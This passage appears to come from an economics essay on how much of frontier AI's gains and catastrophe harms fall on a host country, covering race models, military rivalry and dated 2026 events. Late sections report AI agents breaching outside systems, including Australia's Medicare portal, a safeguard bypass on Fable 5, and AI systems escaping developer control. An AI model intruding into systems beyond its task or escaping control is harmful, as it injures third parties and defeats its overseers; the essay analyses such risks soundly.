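| Firms that adopt AI, with their workers and customers | $40 | 45% | $18 |
| Households that use AI | $40 | 30% | $12 |
| Total | $100 | 42% | $42 |

The host country's share depends on what is counted. Its residents receive 80% of the profits in the first row. Measured by GDP, which counts pay, taxes, foreign suppliers and the productivity of other firms but not consumer surplus, the host receives $30 of $60, or 50%. Including consumer surplus lowers its share to 42%.

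A host can therefore take most of the profit but only a minority of the total benefit. In this example, estimating a from profits alone would give nearly twice the right answer and greatly overstate the gap between the national and global optima. A government that listens mostly to shareholders might make the same mistake and act as if a were higher than it is.

### What lowers the captured share

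Competition shortens the time a developer can charge a high price. The leading Chinese models trail the American ones by months, and Chinese developers release many of theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. Suppose a new American model is worth $100 a year to its users for ten years. If its developer keeps 40% of that value for the first nine months and only 5% after rivals catch up, it keeps about $76 of the $1,000 total, or less than 8%.

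But lower prices reduce the host's share of the total gain much less than they reduce its companies' share, because American users benefit from them too. In the account above, producers receive 20% of the value. If competition cut this to 5% and the difference went to users, split among countries as it is now, the host's share, a, would fall only from 42% to about 39%.

Digital services taxes matter even less at present. Such a tax applies to a foreign technology company's local revenue, so the company cannot avoid it by reporting its profits elsewhere. A 3% tax on all of Anthropic's 2025 sales outside the United States would have raised roughly $50 million, and the company might have passed some of that on to foreign customers through higher prices.

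### What raises the captured share

Automating AI research in the host country could let the developer keep more of the value. thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to build AI systems that improve their successors, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If the plan worked and the leader's advantage grew instead of fading after a few months, the developer could charge more or keep its best systems for its own use. If producers received 50% of the value instead of 20%, the host country's share (a in the account) would rise to about 49%.

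Job losses abroad would have a similar effect. Suppose a foreign firm replaces work costing $100 with an American AI service costing $30, and ignore the cost of running the service. If the displaced worker finds a new job at the same pay, the foreign country gains $70 and the developer gains $30, so the host's share is 30%. If the new job pays only $60, the foreign country's net gain drops to $30 and the host's share rises to 50%, even though the developer still gains $30.

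Controls on chip exports keep the most advanced computing, and the work that depends on it, in the host country and the places it approves. They can also hurt the host's own companies. According to IANS, Anthropic warns investors that future controls could limit where it and its partners can build data centres, constrain its expansion abroad and raise its costs.

A host can raise its share while making itself poorer. Suppose that, in the $100 account, restrictions destroy half of the $50 that foreign firms and households gain and cost American shareholders $3 in lost sales. The world's gain falls to $72 and the host's falls from $42 to $39, so the host's share rises from 42% to 54% although nobody is better off. The host has slightly less reason to develop AI quickly, but the globally optimal speed falls much further, so the gap between the host's preferred speed and the optimal one grows.

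### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The US order of June 2026 barring foreigners from using two Anthropic models shows how hard it is to keep benefits at home this way. The order came three days after the models' release and took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for all customers, including Americans.

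Americans therefore lost access along with everyone else. Anthropic's older models stayed available to all, so users lost the difference between the new models and the next best available.

A set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, after the government approved it on 26 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 30 June the company was still working with the government to extend access to other domestic and foreign partners. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days, so some American organisations got a head start only with Mythos 5.

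The stated purpose was security, not economic advantage. The government was worried about a technique that researchers at Amazon had used to get around Fable 5's safeguards and make the model find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, but if it is right, foreigners could have got the same help from a Chinese model. In Fortune (2026), a Commerce Department spokesman also mentioned advantage, saying that the department had worked to "ensure America remains the global leader in AI" while protecting security.

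Controls of this kind could also burden American companies that use the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises that the controls can apply to a customer's foreign employees, contractors and affiliates, including when the customer's software sends requests to a restricted model automatically. An American bank with an office in London, for example, would have to work out which of its staff may use which tools.

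Priority access for chosen partners is easier to administer than a ban based on nationality, and the government tried it with more than one developer. It asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Priority access would raise the share of economic value the host country keeps if the partners were mostly American and their head start lasted long enough for them to win business from foreign competitors. A head start of a few days or weeks is unlikely to be enough.

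### A range for the captured share

For the gains from American systems, a defensible range for a is about 0.2 to 0.6, with 0.4 as a reasonable central value. The low end assumes that producers keep 2% of the value, as in Nordhaus's estimate, and that American residents receive 50% of the producers' share and 20% of the users' gains. At the high end, the assumed figures are 40%, 80% and 50%, respectively. The earlier worked example used 0.5, which is within this range but above the central value.

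A comparable range can't be estimated for China because there is no similar evidence on its developers' profits or their users' gains. The more models these developers release with open weights, the less they are likely to earn from users abroad.

The main uncertainty is the host's share of the gains to users, including firms. In the account of $100, this share is 37.5%. Raising it from 20% to 50%, with everything else held constant, increases a from 0.28 to 0.52. Raising the host's share of producers' gains from 50% to 80% increases a only from 0.40 to 0.46. A survey in India, Brazil and Germany like that of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, along with a study of what firms there gain, would therefore narrow the range more than a complete list of Anthropic's shareholders.

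## Military advantage as a positional good

The economic gains from frontier AI can spread abroad through trade and lower prices, but a military lead cannot, because one country is ahead only if another is behind. The earlier example with a strategic gain assumed that other countries lose exactly what the host gains. Real military advantages fit that assumption to different degrees.

### Positional, public and private goods

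The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in the 1970s. He compared competition for such goods to a crowd watching a parade, where one person who stands on tiptoe sees better, but nobody gets a better view if everyone does it. The economist Robert Frank later likened spending on positional goods to an arms race. Each buyer's spending lowers the standing of the others, so all of them might be better off if a limit applied to everyone.

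A public good is nearly the opposite of a positional good, because one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. An ordinary private gain benefits its owner regardless of what other people have. A single AI system can produce all three. If it designs a vaccine and its owners publish the recipe, the knowledge is a public good. If it helps a factory waste less steel, the factory has a private gain. If it helps a navy find enemy submarines, the navy has a positional gain, because the enemy's submarines are now less safe.

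### The rivalry coefficient

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, express rivalry between two countries in one line. Country i's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's:

Uᵢ = mᵢ − ψmⱼ

Here m is a country's capability and ψ (psi) is the rivalry coefficient, which measures how much each unit of the rival's capability reduces that country's payoff. The two countries' payoffs add up to (1 − ψ)(mᵢ + mⱼ). When ψ is 1, this total is zero however capable the two countries become.

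Suppose one country has a capability of 60 and the other 50. With ψ at 1, their payoffs are 10 and −10. If both add 20 units of capability, their payoffs stay the same, so any money they spent or risks they took to do so gained them nothing. With ψ at 0.5, the same advance makes each country better off by 10. If ψ were above 1, the advance would make both worse off.

The formula doesn't establish Catalini and colleagues' conclusion that rivalry pushes both sides to the lowest workable level of safety, because it leaves out the harm from a catastrophe. If safety slows capability and a disaster does no harm, a country with no rival would cut safety too. A higher ψ also doesn't make a country try harder, since an extra unit of its own capability is always worth one unit to it. The parameter ψ measures how much of the two countries' effort cancels out. To explain why rivalry makes countries less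 careful, a model would also have to include the harm from a disaster and a reward that depends on who is ahead.

### Three hard cases

Defensive cyber capability is often not positional. If an American AI system finds a flaw in software that both countries use, and the maker fixes it, Chinese hospitals and banks become safer too. In the formula, ψ would be negative, because each country gains from the other's progress. Catalini and colleagues describe security tools as a public good when developers share them openly. But a system that finds flaws for repair can also find them for attack, and a country that keeps a flaw secret gains an advantage over everyone whose software still has it. Even pure defence can threaten a rival if it lets a country attack without fear of retaliation.

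Nuclear deterrence doesn't seem to require more warheads than a rival has, but how many are enough depends partly on the rival's capability. A good that looks absolute can therefore become positional when technology changes. Suppose a country needs 200 of its warheads to survive a first strike. If a rival could destroy half of the arsenal, 400 would be enough, and another hundred would add little. If AI helped the rival find and destroy 90% of it, the country would need 2,000. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that AI could make missiles and submarines much easier to locate, and that even a mistaken belief in such an ability could undermine deterrence.

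Allies are a different kind of exception, because a lead that threatens one country can benefit another. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, think it unlikely that Britain would sacrifice safety to catch up with a new American weapon, whereas Russia might. If allies share the leader's protection, their gains may bring the world's total above zero. Those gains are less secure if the leader can withdraw its help.

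The total can also be below zero. A country that expects to fall permanently behind may start a war to prevent it, which would harm both sides and their neighbours. Some people would also reject the zero-sum accounting on moral grounds, because they believe the world would be better off under one leader than another. A value of 1 for ψ is therefore a reasonable starting point for a direct military rivalry between two hostile states, but too high for cyber defence or relations between allies.

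### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition for first place leads careful teams to take risks. In its model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

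A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Suppose that all have chosen the same safety level and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε:

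1. Its score rises, so its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team. The winning system works with probability s, and e is how much the team prefers its own success to a rival's.
3. The team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case its system is now more dangerous. This costs it ε/n.
4. It therefore keeps cutting as long as se/μ is greater than 1/n. The other teams do the same, and they all stop at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1.

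With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, both settle at a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team still wins half the time, as it would if both had been perfectly safe, because each team's safety cuts cancel the advantage the other gained from its own.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues also cover teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. They give the following chances of disaster:

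| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. A wider range of capability (a larger μ) also reduces it, because cutting corners then does less to change who wins. Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

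Information also affects safety, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble. If capabilities are public, the leader needs only enough of an edge to make the runner-up give up, and its safety level is its lead divided by e. Close races are therefore more dangerous in this model. With e at 1, a lead of 0.3 produces a 70% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more produces none.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that teams choose their safety level only once, the team with the best score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The percentages illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate the danger of any real race.

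### When luck affects who wins

Research involves luck, so the stronger side doesn't always win the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds this luck to the Armstrong model. Two states again trade safety for performance, and the payoffs have the same form, but better performance now only raises a state's probability of winning. The size of that increase depends on a parameter, m, called decisiveness. A state whose performance is 0.5 higher than its rival's wins about 62% of the time when m is 1 and over 99% of the time when m is 10.

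More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety has a larger effect on the odds of winning. When states learn each other's capabilities, those far apart compete less, while those close together drastically reduce safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is larger unless decisiveness is high. In races where luck plays a large part, public knowledge of capabilities is therefore safer than private knowledge, and the earlier warning about information doesn't hold.

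The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, illustrates the danger of not knowing a rival's progress. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to wait for more calculations. The government favoured speed, partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

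In an extension of the model, the loser's technology can also cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser contributes more to the risk relative to the winner, because safety is then partly a public good.

It is unclear how decisive a race for frontier AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with technologies that improve on existing ones, and low decisiveness with those that need a search through many uncertain ideas. The race would therefore be more decisive, and more dangerous, if more computing power reliably produces better AI than if progress depends on unpredictable discoveries.

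### When states can wait

In both of those models each side makes one choice, whereas Stafford and colleagues model a race that unfolds over time. Two states gradually learn about a risky technology, and in each period either can deploy it or wait. A state that deploys the most powerful version it can build is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster, because it understands that version less well. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without danger. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Since e is below 1, a disaster is worse than defeat.

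In the model from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, whether a closer race is more dangerous depends on how hostile and capable the lagging state is. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so catching up raises the danger. But a hostile laggard that is nearly as capable as the leader will cut corners, and the danger falls if it draws level. Stafford and colleagues compare this second laggard to a runner who is a little behind near the end of a race and can win only by cheating. Runners who are level have less reason to cheat, and those far behind give up.

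Making the technology safer can also make a disaster more likely. In one example with low enmity (e = 0.3), Stafford and colleagues vary the chance that a full-strength deployment causes a disaster. When that chance is above about 20%, both states can hold back from deploying while one is ahead. When it is below about 17%, they always deploy at full strength. A reduction from 21% to 16% would therefore make each deployment safer but could raise the total risk over the whole race. Further safety improvements would then reduce the total risk, because the states would already be deploying at full strength.

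Enmity is the only factor in this model that makes a disaster more likely whenever it has an effect. It does the same in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Enmity has the role that ψ seems meant to have, but it also changes behaviour, because each side can make a rival's victory less likely by moving faster. How much a race reduces safety therefore depends heavily on how bad each side thinks losing would be.

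### A calibration for three laboratories

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of competing for a prize from the effect of ignoring harm to others. The paper models three companies, rather than states, passing through a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys all three companies' stakes. If no catastrophe occurs, they compete for a prize of fixed size, and arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning it.

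The prize is a positional good in the strict sense, because no laboratory's odds of winning would change if every laboratory arrived a month earlier. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

In Gan's baseline, racing laboratories put half their computing power into making AI more capable. Takeoff lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, takeoff lasts 69 months and the probability of catastrophe is 5.8%. Slower development helps because safety knowledge has more time to build up before the most dangerous stages.

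To find out how much of this gap comes from the contest, Gan removes one incentive at a time:

| What drives the laboratories | Computing spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The prize, with each counting a third of the hazard it creates | 50% | 75% |
| The prize, with each counting all of the hazard it creates | 3.1% | 33% |
| No prize for speed, with each counting a third of the hazard it creates | 0.33% | 12% |
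| A common rule | 0.06% | 5.8% |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If the laboratories already count all of the hazard they create, the probability starts at 33%, and removing the contest closes only 39% of the original gap. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because each problem magnifies the other. A laboratory that ignores most of the danger will accept more of it for the same prize.

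All of these numbers depend on a scenario, with the 18 months and the 75% taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half of their computing on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to do so. This assumes part of the result, because the contest has to account for any speed that the other incentives don't explain. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%.

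The common rule is also far stricter than governments are likely to accept, because it nearly stops capability research. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 47%.

Requiring more safety work without limiting speed achieves less than doing both. If every laboratory had to raise the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%, the laboratories would put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 53.6%. A common rule that also limited speed, with the same share for safety, would lower it to 4.1%. Restraint by a single laboratory also helps little. If one adopted the slow pace alone, its rivals would cut their research only from 50% to 35% of computing, and the probability would be 57%.

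The 65% figure should not be applied to the United States and China, because a state's prize includes security as well as money, and its losses include the lives of its residents, which don't count in a company's payoff. The reasoning still applies, so an agreement that removed the strategic prize could slow both states a great deal, even if neither came to care more about foreigners.

### Would a lead be decisive?

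These models assume, but do not show, that there is a prize for winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that the loser's market share will be about zero, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* leaves the size of the winner's advantage open. For states, the extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a lead large enough to "achieve complete world domination".

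Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out the argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could give one country a military advantage. AGI means AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work. It could automate most or all labour, and large numbers of AI systems working together could speed up science and production. The country that controlled them would gain a large economic and technological lead, which it could turn into military superiority. If AI also accelerated AI research, a small lead could quickly become a large one.

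Their main objection is that the lead might have to be very large. The most advanced AI might easily defeat a country that had only today's systems but not one a single step behind, so the leader might need to be fifteen steps ahead. Such a lead would be hard to build if each further advance required ever more computing while rivals could copy existing advances more cheaply, for example by training their own models on the leader's outputs. Chinese developers are months behind, which suggests that the present lead is far too small.

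If progress accelerates, a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in capability. In Gan's scenario, the first half of takeoff lasts about 15 months and the second half about three. A rival three months behind would be only halfway through when the leader finished. The rival would still finish three months later, so the leader would have to use its advantage quickly or find a way to keep it.

Slow adoption makes it difficult to turn AI into military dominance. Ding and Dafoe (2023), whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, studied earlier general-purpose technologies and consider it unlikely that a country could do so quickly. Armies need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and better software doesn't quickly create the factories to build them. This argument is weaker for cyber operations and intelligence, where software is itself the weapon or performs most of the task. For example,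 an AI system that could find every hidden missile might matter long before a country could manufacture new missiles.

Rivals can also take counter-measures. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level 5 means being able to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. A rival could therefore steal the leading model and catch up, if it had the skill and computing power to use it. It could also sabotage or bomb data centres. AI might strengthen the leader's defences, and a rival might not dare to attack. But if sabotage became impossible and missiles were the only option left, the lead would be more likely to start a war, even though it would be safer from theft.

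Finally, no country would have the advantage if the developers of the winning system lost control of it. The runaway progress that could create a decisive lead would also leave less time to make that system safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think that even a very rapid acceleration might not give any state dominance.

Lasting world domination would require a country to overcome all these obstacles, so it is much less likely than a temporary advantage in cyber operations or intelligence. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of either, because the evidence is mostly analogies and scenarios. A temporary advantage would still be positional, but losing it to a rival would be less frightening, which corresponds to lower enmity in the race models. In the two-team example where everyone's capabilities are public and μ is 1, halving enmity reduces the chance of disaster from 67%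 to 42%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a payoff table to show how these doubts should affect a state's choice. In the view they criticise, each of two countries gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, racing is better whatever the rival does. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the lead may not be decisive. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

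That is true only in the strict sense. With the new numbers, a country does equally well either way if its rival holds back, but still does better by racing if its rival races. Any doubt about the rival therefore favours racing, unless holding back also makes the rival more likely to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it does. If a country's restraint raised the chance of its rival's restraint from 20% to 60%, holding back would be worth 1.8 on average and racing 1.4. They intend their numbers only as a ranking of outcomes, but the example shows how much depends on the rival's response.

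Belief that a lead is valuable can also affect policy, even if the belief is wrong. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expects the race between the leading AI powers to intensify as AGI approaches. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. If China's leaders see the American lead in the same way, each government will see the other's efforts to protect itself as a reason to hurry.

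## Where the harm of a catastrophe short of extinction would fall

The gap between the national and global optima also depends on the harm share, h, the fraction of a catastrophe's harm that the host's residents bear. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so estimates of h rely on earlier disasters and on scenarios. These estimates vary widely, and the American share is about 6% in one case and 31% in another.

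### Deaths, dollars and incomes

Part of the difference comes from how one measures harm. Suppose an American who earns $80,000 a year loses $8,000 in a disaster, and a Malawian who earns $600 a year loses $300. The American bears 96% of the total loss in dollars. But the American loses a tenth of a year's income and the Malawian loses half, so the American bears only 17% of the total if each loss is measured as a fraction of income. If only the Malawian dies, the American's share of the deaths is zero.

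Deaths are a suitable measure of harm for a pandemic, and lost output for a financial crisis. If a disaster causes both, h has no single value until someone decides how much output is worth a life.

### An AI-assisted pandemic

COVID-19 is the best analogue for a pandemic started by someone who used AI to engineer a pathogen, because it reached nearly every country and researchers have estimated the deaths in each. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated 14.83 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. These are deaths above the number expected in normal times, so they include people who died because hospitals were full. The United States, with about 4% of the world's people, had 932,000 of these deaths, or 6.3%. India, with about 18% of the world's people, had 4.74 million, or 32%.

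Only 100 countries had monthly national death records, and in Africa only six out of 47 did. The world total could therefore be between 13.23 million and 16.58 million, which would put the American share between 5.6% and 7.0%. A separate analysis, *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, has a higher estimate of American deaths (1.13 million) and a lower estimate of Indian deaths (4.07 million), but the American share calculated from its figures is also just over 6%.

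Wealth protected some rich countries more than others. High-income countries had 15% of the excess deaths and lower-middle-income countries had 53%, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*. That 15% is close to the high-income countries' share of the world's population, but Australia, Japan and New Zealand had few excess deaths throughout the two years. A rich host could therefore bear well under its population share of the deaths, as Japan did, or about one and a half times its share, as the United States did.

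COVID-19 was most dangerous to old people, which raised the toll in rich countries, where people are older. An engineered pathogen that killed children and young adults as readily would shift the burden towards countries with young populations and weak hospitals. It could also be much deadlier than COVID-19. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about 1% of the world's population, compared with 0.13% for COVID-19 in 2021, and Msemburi and colleagues calculate that the 1918 rate would have meant 75 million deaths in 2020. An attacker can also choose where to release a pathogen, and a group that hated the United States might release it there.

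The 6.3% share of deaths cannot be compared directly with the captured share of about 0.4, which is measured in dollars. The United States has 4% of the world's people and about a quarter of its output, so it is roughly eight times as rich per person as the rest of the world. If an analyst converts deaths into dollars in proportion to average income, one American death counts as much as eight deaths abroad, and h rises from 6.3% to 35%. The host's preferred speed, which is a/h times the global optimum, is then about 1.1 times that optimum.

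Many people would reject a rule that counts one American life as eight foreign ones. They can weight all lives equally, as long as they also weight people equally when counting the gains. Each dollar that a foreigner gains from AI then counts eight times as much, which lowers a from 0.4 to about 0.08 and gives a ratio of 1.2. Comparing gains in dollars with harm in deaths gives a ratio of more than 6, but only because it mixes units. The equal-weight calculation assumes that the foreigners who gain from AI are no richer than the average foreigner. If they are richer, as seems likely, their dollars should count for less and the ratio would be higher than 1.2.

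### A large cyberattack

In 2017 Russia's military intelligence agency released NotPetya, software that destroyed data on the computers it reached. It targeted Ukraine, which had about 80% of the affected systems, according to *NotPetya (2017)*, a summary by the NATO-linked cyber defence centre CCDCOE. But it spread to more than 60 countries, including Russia, and most of the cost fell outside Ukraine. The usual estimate of the worldwide damage is $10 billion. Johansmeyer's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* puts Ukraine's share at $560 million at most, or 5.6%.

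Some large companies lost as much as a country. A list on Zinio, a digital newsstand, gives losses of $870 million for the drug maker Merck, $400 million for FedEx through a European subsidiary, and $188 million for the snack company Mondelēz. These three American companies account for nearly 15% of the worldwide total, several times the American share of world population. Relative to income, Ukraine suffered far more, losing up to 0.5% of its GDP, while the three companies' losses were less than 0.01% of American GDP.

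Johansmeyer doubts that the damage in Ukraine was that large. The 0.5% figure comes from a Ukrainian finance minister, who called it his "boldest assumption", and the true loss may have been as low as $200 million. Johansmeyer concludes that cyberattacks do limited and temporary damage. That is a fair reading of the attacks so far, but they are weak evidence about attacks by AI systems more capable than any past attacker.

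NotPetya is a good analogue in that it did much of its damage in places its makers had not targeted. It is less useful for estimating h because it started in Ukraine, which had few direct business connections with the largest economies. Some security experts thought this had prevented a much worse disaster. Similar software that started in the United States would have many more routes, both to other American companies and to the rest of the world.

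A scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies comes closer to a catastrophe. The Lloyd's paper *Counting the economic cost* estimates the output that would be lost over five years if an attack disabled a major payments system. The estimated loss is $16 trillion in the worst case and averages $3.5 trillion across three levels of severity. Of that average, the United States loses $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion.

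The American share of the harm is therefore 31%, more than the country's quarter of world output and over seven times its share of world population. Lloyd's explains that service economies depend more on information technology than economies built on farming or heavy manufacturing, and its estimates also account for online shopping and the size of each country's financial sector. China's share of the harm is 13%, somewhat below its share of world population. The two host countries can therefore bear very different shares of the harm from the same disaster.

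These estimates come from a model, so they partly reflect its assumptions about who depends on electronic payments. Lloyd's also considers such an attack very hard to carry out, because payment companies mostly run separate software and keep sensitive data apart. The scenario covers lost output but not deaths. An attack on power or water could kill people, and then a country's supply of generators and clean water would matter more than the size of its financial sector.

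### A financial or supply-chain breakdown

AI systems that trade securities, route ships or manage inventory could fail together, perhaps because many companies rely on the same model. The country where such a failure starts may not be the one that loses most. The financial crisis of 2008 is a partial analogue. It began in the American mortgage market, but in 2009 output fell more in Germany and Japan than in the United States, while China's economy kept growing. Germany and Japan depended heavily on exports, and their foreign customers stopped buying.

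The 2008 financial crisis was slow enough for governments to respond. Central banks lent to banks for months, and the International Monetary Fund lent to countries that ran short of money. But automated systems might fail within hours, and officials might not know which ones to switch off.

If a breakdown disrupted food supplies, deaths could fall mainly on countries that import food. Research on nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight, covers an extreme case. Suppose two countries each need 100 units of food. One grows 140 and exports 40, and the other grows 70 and imports 30. If harvests fall by 30% everywhere and exports stop, the first country has 98 units, nearly all it needs, and the second has 49, enough for about half its people. The United States exports a great deal of grain, so its share of the deaths in such a disaster could be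 close to zero.

The comparison holds for export bans, which governments could impose in any severe shortage, but not for the harvest, because a computer failure would not destroy crops. It would threaten fuel, fertiliser, refrigeration and transport, and the rich host country is vulnerable to such disruption too. An American city gets most of its food through long, computerised supply chains, whereas a family that eats what it grows would be barely affected if they failed.

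### AI systems out of control

No past disaster with harm figures by country closely resembles a loss of control over AI that people eventually contain. The NotPetya malware comes closest, because its makers could not confine it and it damaged their own country, but it could not adapt when people tried to stop it.

The location of computing is a better guide to h. AI systems that escaped their developers' control would need powerful computers to keep running, and many of those are in the host country. Containing the systems might mean shutting down data centres for weeks, along with the banks, hospitals and offices that depend on them. The host would suffer much of the harm, possibly a larger share than its share of world output. Foreign customers would suffer some of it and have no say in when the shutdown ended. If the systems instead used a pathogen or attacked food supplies, the deaths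 would follow the patterns described above.

Incidents in 2026 show that systems built in one country can reach organisations in another. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and many other platforms. A Harvard economist writes in Business Standard that the models did no serious harm. Three other American developers, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have also disclosed that their agents accessed outside systems, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

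In the clearest case of harm to another country, the OpenAI agent breached the health-statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on 19 June local time. The agent was researching medical spending. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent also visited three other Australian sites, where it obtained only public information. Australia's defence minister called the impact "relatively minor".

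These incidents are too few and too small to yield an estimate of h. The sample is also incomplete, because several incidents were found only when the developer searched its own records. Australia's systems had not detected the breach.

### What an affected government could do

Australia depended on OpenAI, an American company, even to learn of the breach. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August but did not notify Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for public tip-offs. Australia was responsible for some of the later delay, as officials did not look at the email until the next day and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

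Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Several Australian experts wanted the government to prosecute the company, and the mathematician Maurice Chiodo argued that governments should enforce their existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones. But the federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime, and OpenAI is not expected to face any consequences, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a compilation of other outlets' reports.

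Australia responded mainly by planning new rules of its own. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review. It promised a safety regulator with power to fine AI companies and said it would consider a new offence of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Such rules could make developers more careful in future if they have staff, customers or assets in Australia that a court can reach.

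Private victims also face legal uncertainty when the harm crosses borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He did not sue, but the case raised the questions of which country's courts should hear such a claim and which law they should apply. The uncertainty is greater when a local company builds a product on a foreign model, because the developer's share of the blame is also unsettled.

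Compensation would matter for h because it moves harm back to the host. If the host's residents paid for a fraction c of the harm to foreigners, their share of the total would rise to:

h + c(1 − h)

A host with an h of 8% that had to cover a quarter of foreign losses would bear 31% of the total loss. Compensation can raise the host's share this way only if the loss is small enough to pay. In Lloyd's average scenario, countries other than the United States lose $2.4 trillion, which no AI developer could cover, and money cannot compensate the dead. A company that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it also has no reason to fear a larger bill. For harm on this scale, the host government itself would have to promise to pay, and nobody could easily force it to keep that promise.

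### Two scenarios for a rich, digital host

In the first scenario, AI agents disable a major payments system, and the losses are distributed across countries as Lloyd's estimates. A host that resembles the United States, with 4% of the world's people and a quarter of its output, would bear 31% of the harm in dollars. When the harm is adjusted for income so that everyone counts equally, the host's share is about 5%, still slightly more than its share of the world's population.

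In the second scenario, a terrorist group uses AI to make a pathogen and releases it abroad. The host closes its borders early and vaccinates its residents first, and their death rate is a quarter of the rate elsewhere. For every 0.96 deaths abroad there are 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 deaths in the host, so the host's share of deaths is 0.01/0.97, or about 1%. If each death in the host is valued at eight times a death abroad, the host's share of the harm in dollars is about 8%.

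| | Payments attack | Pandemic that the host holds back |
|---|---|---|
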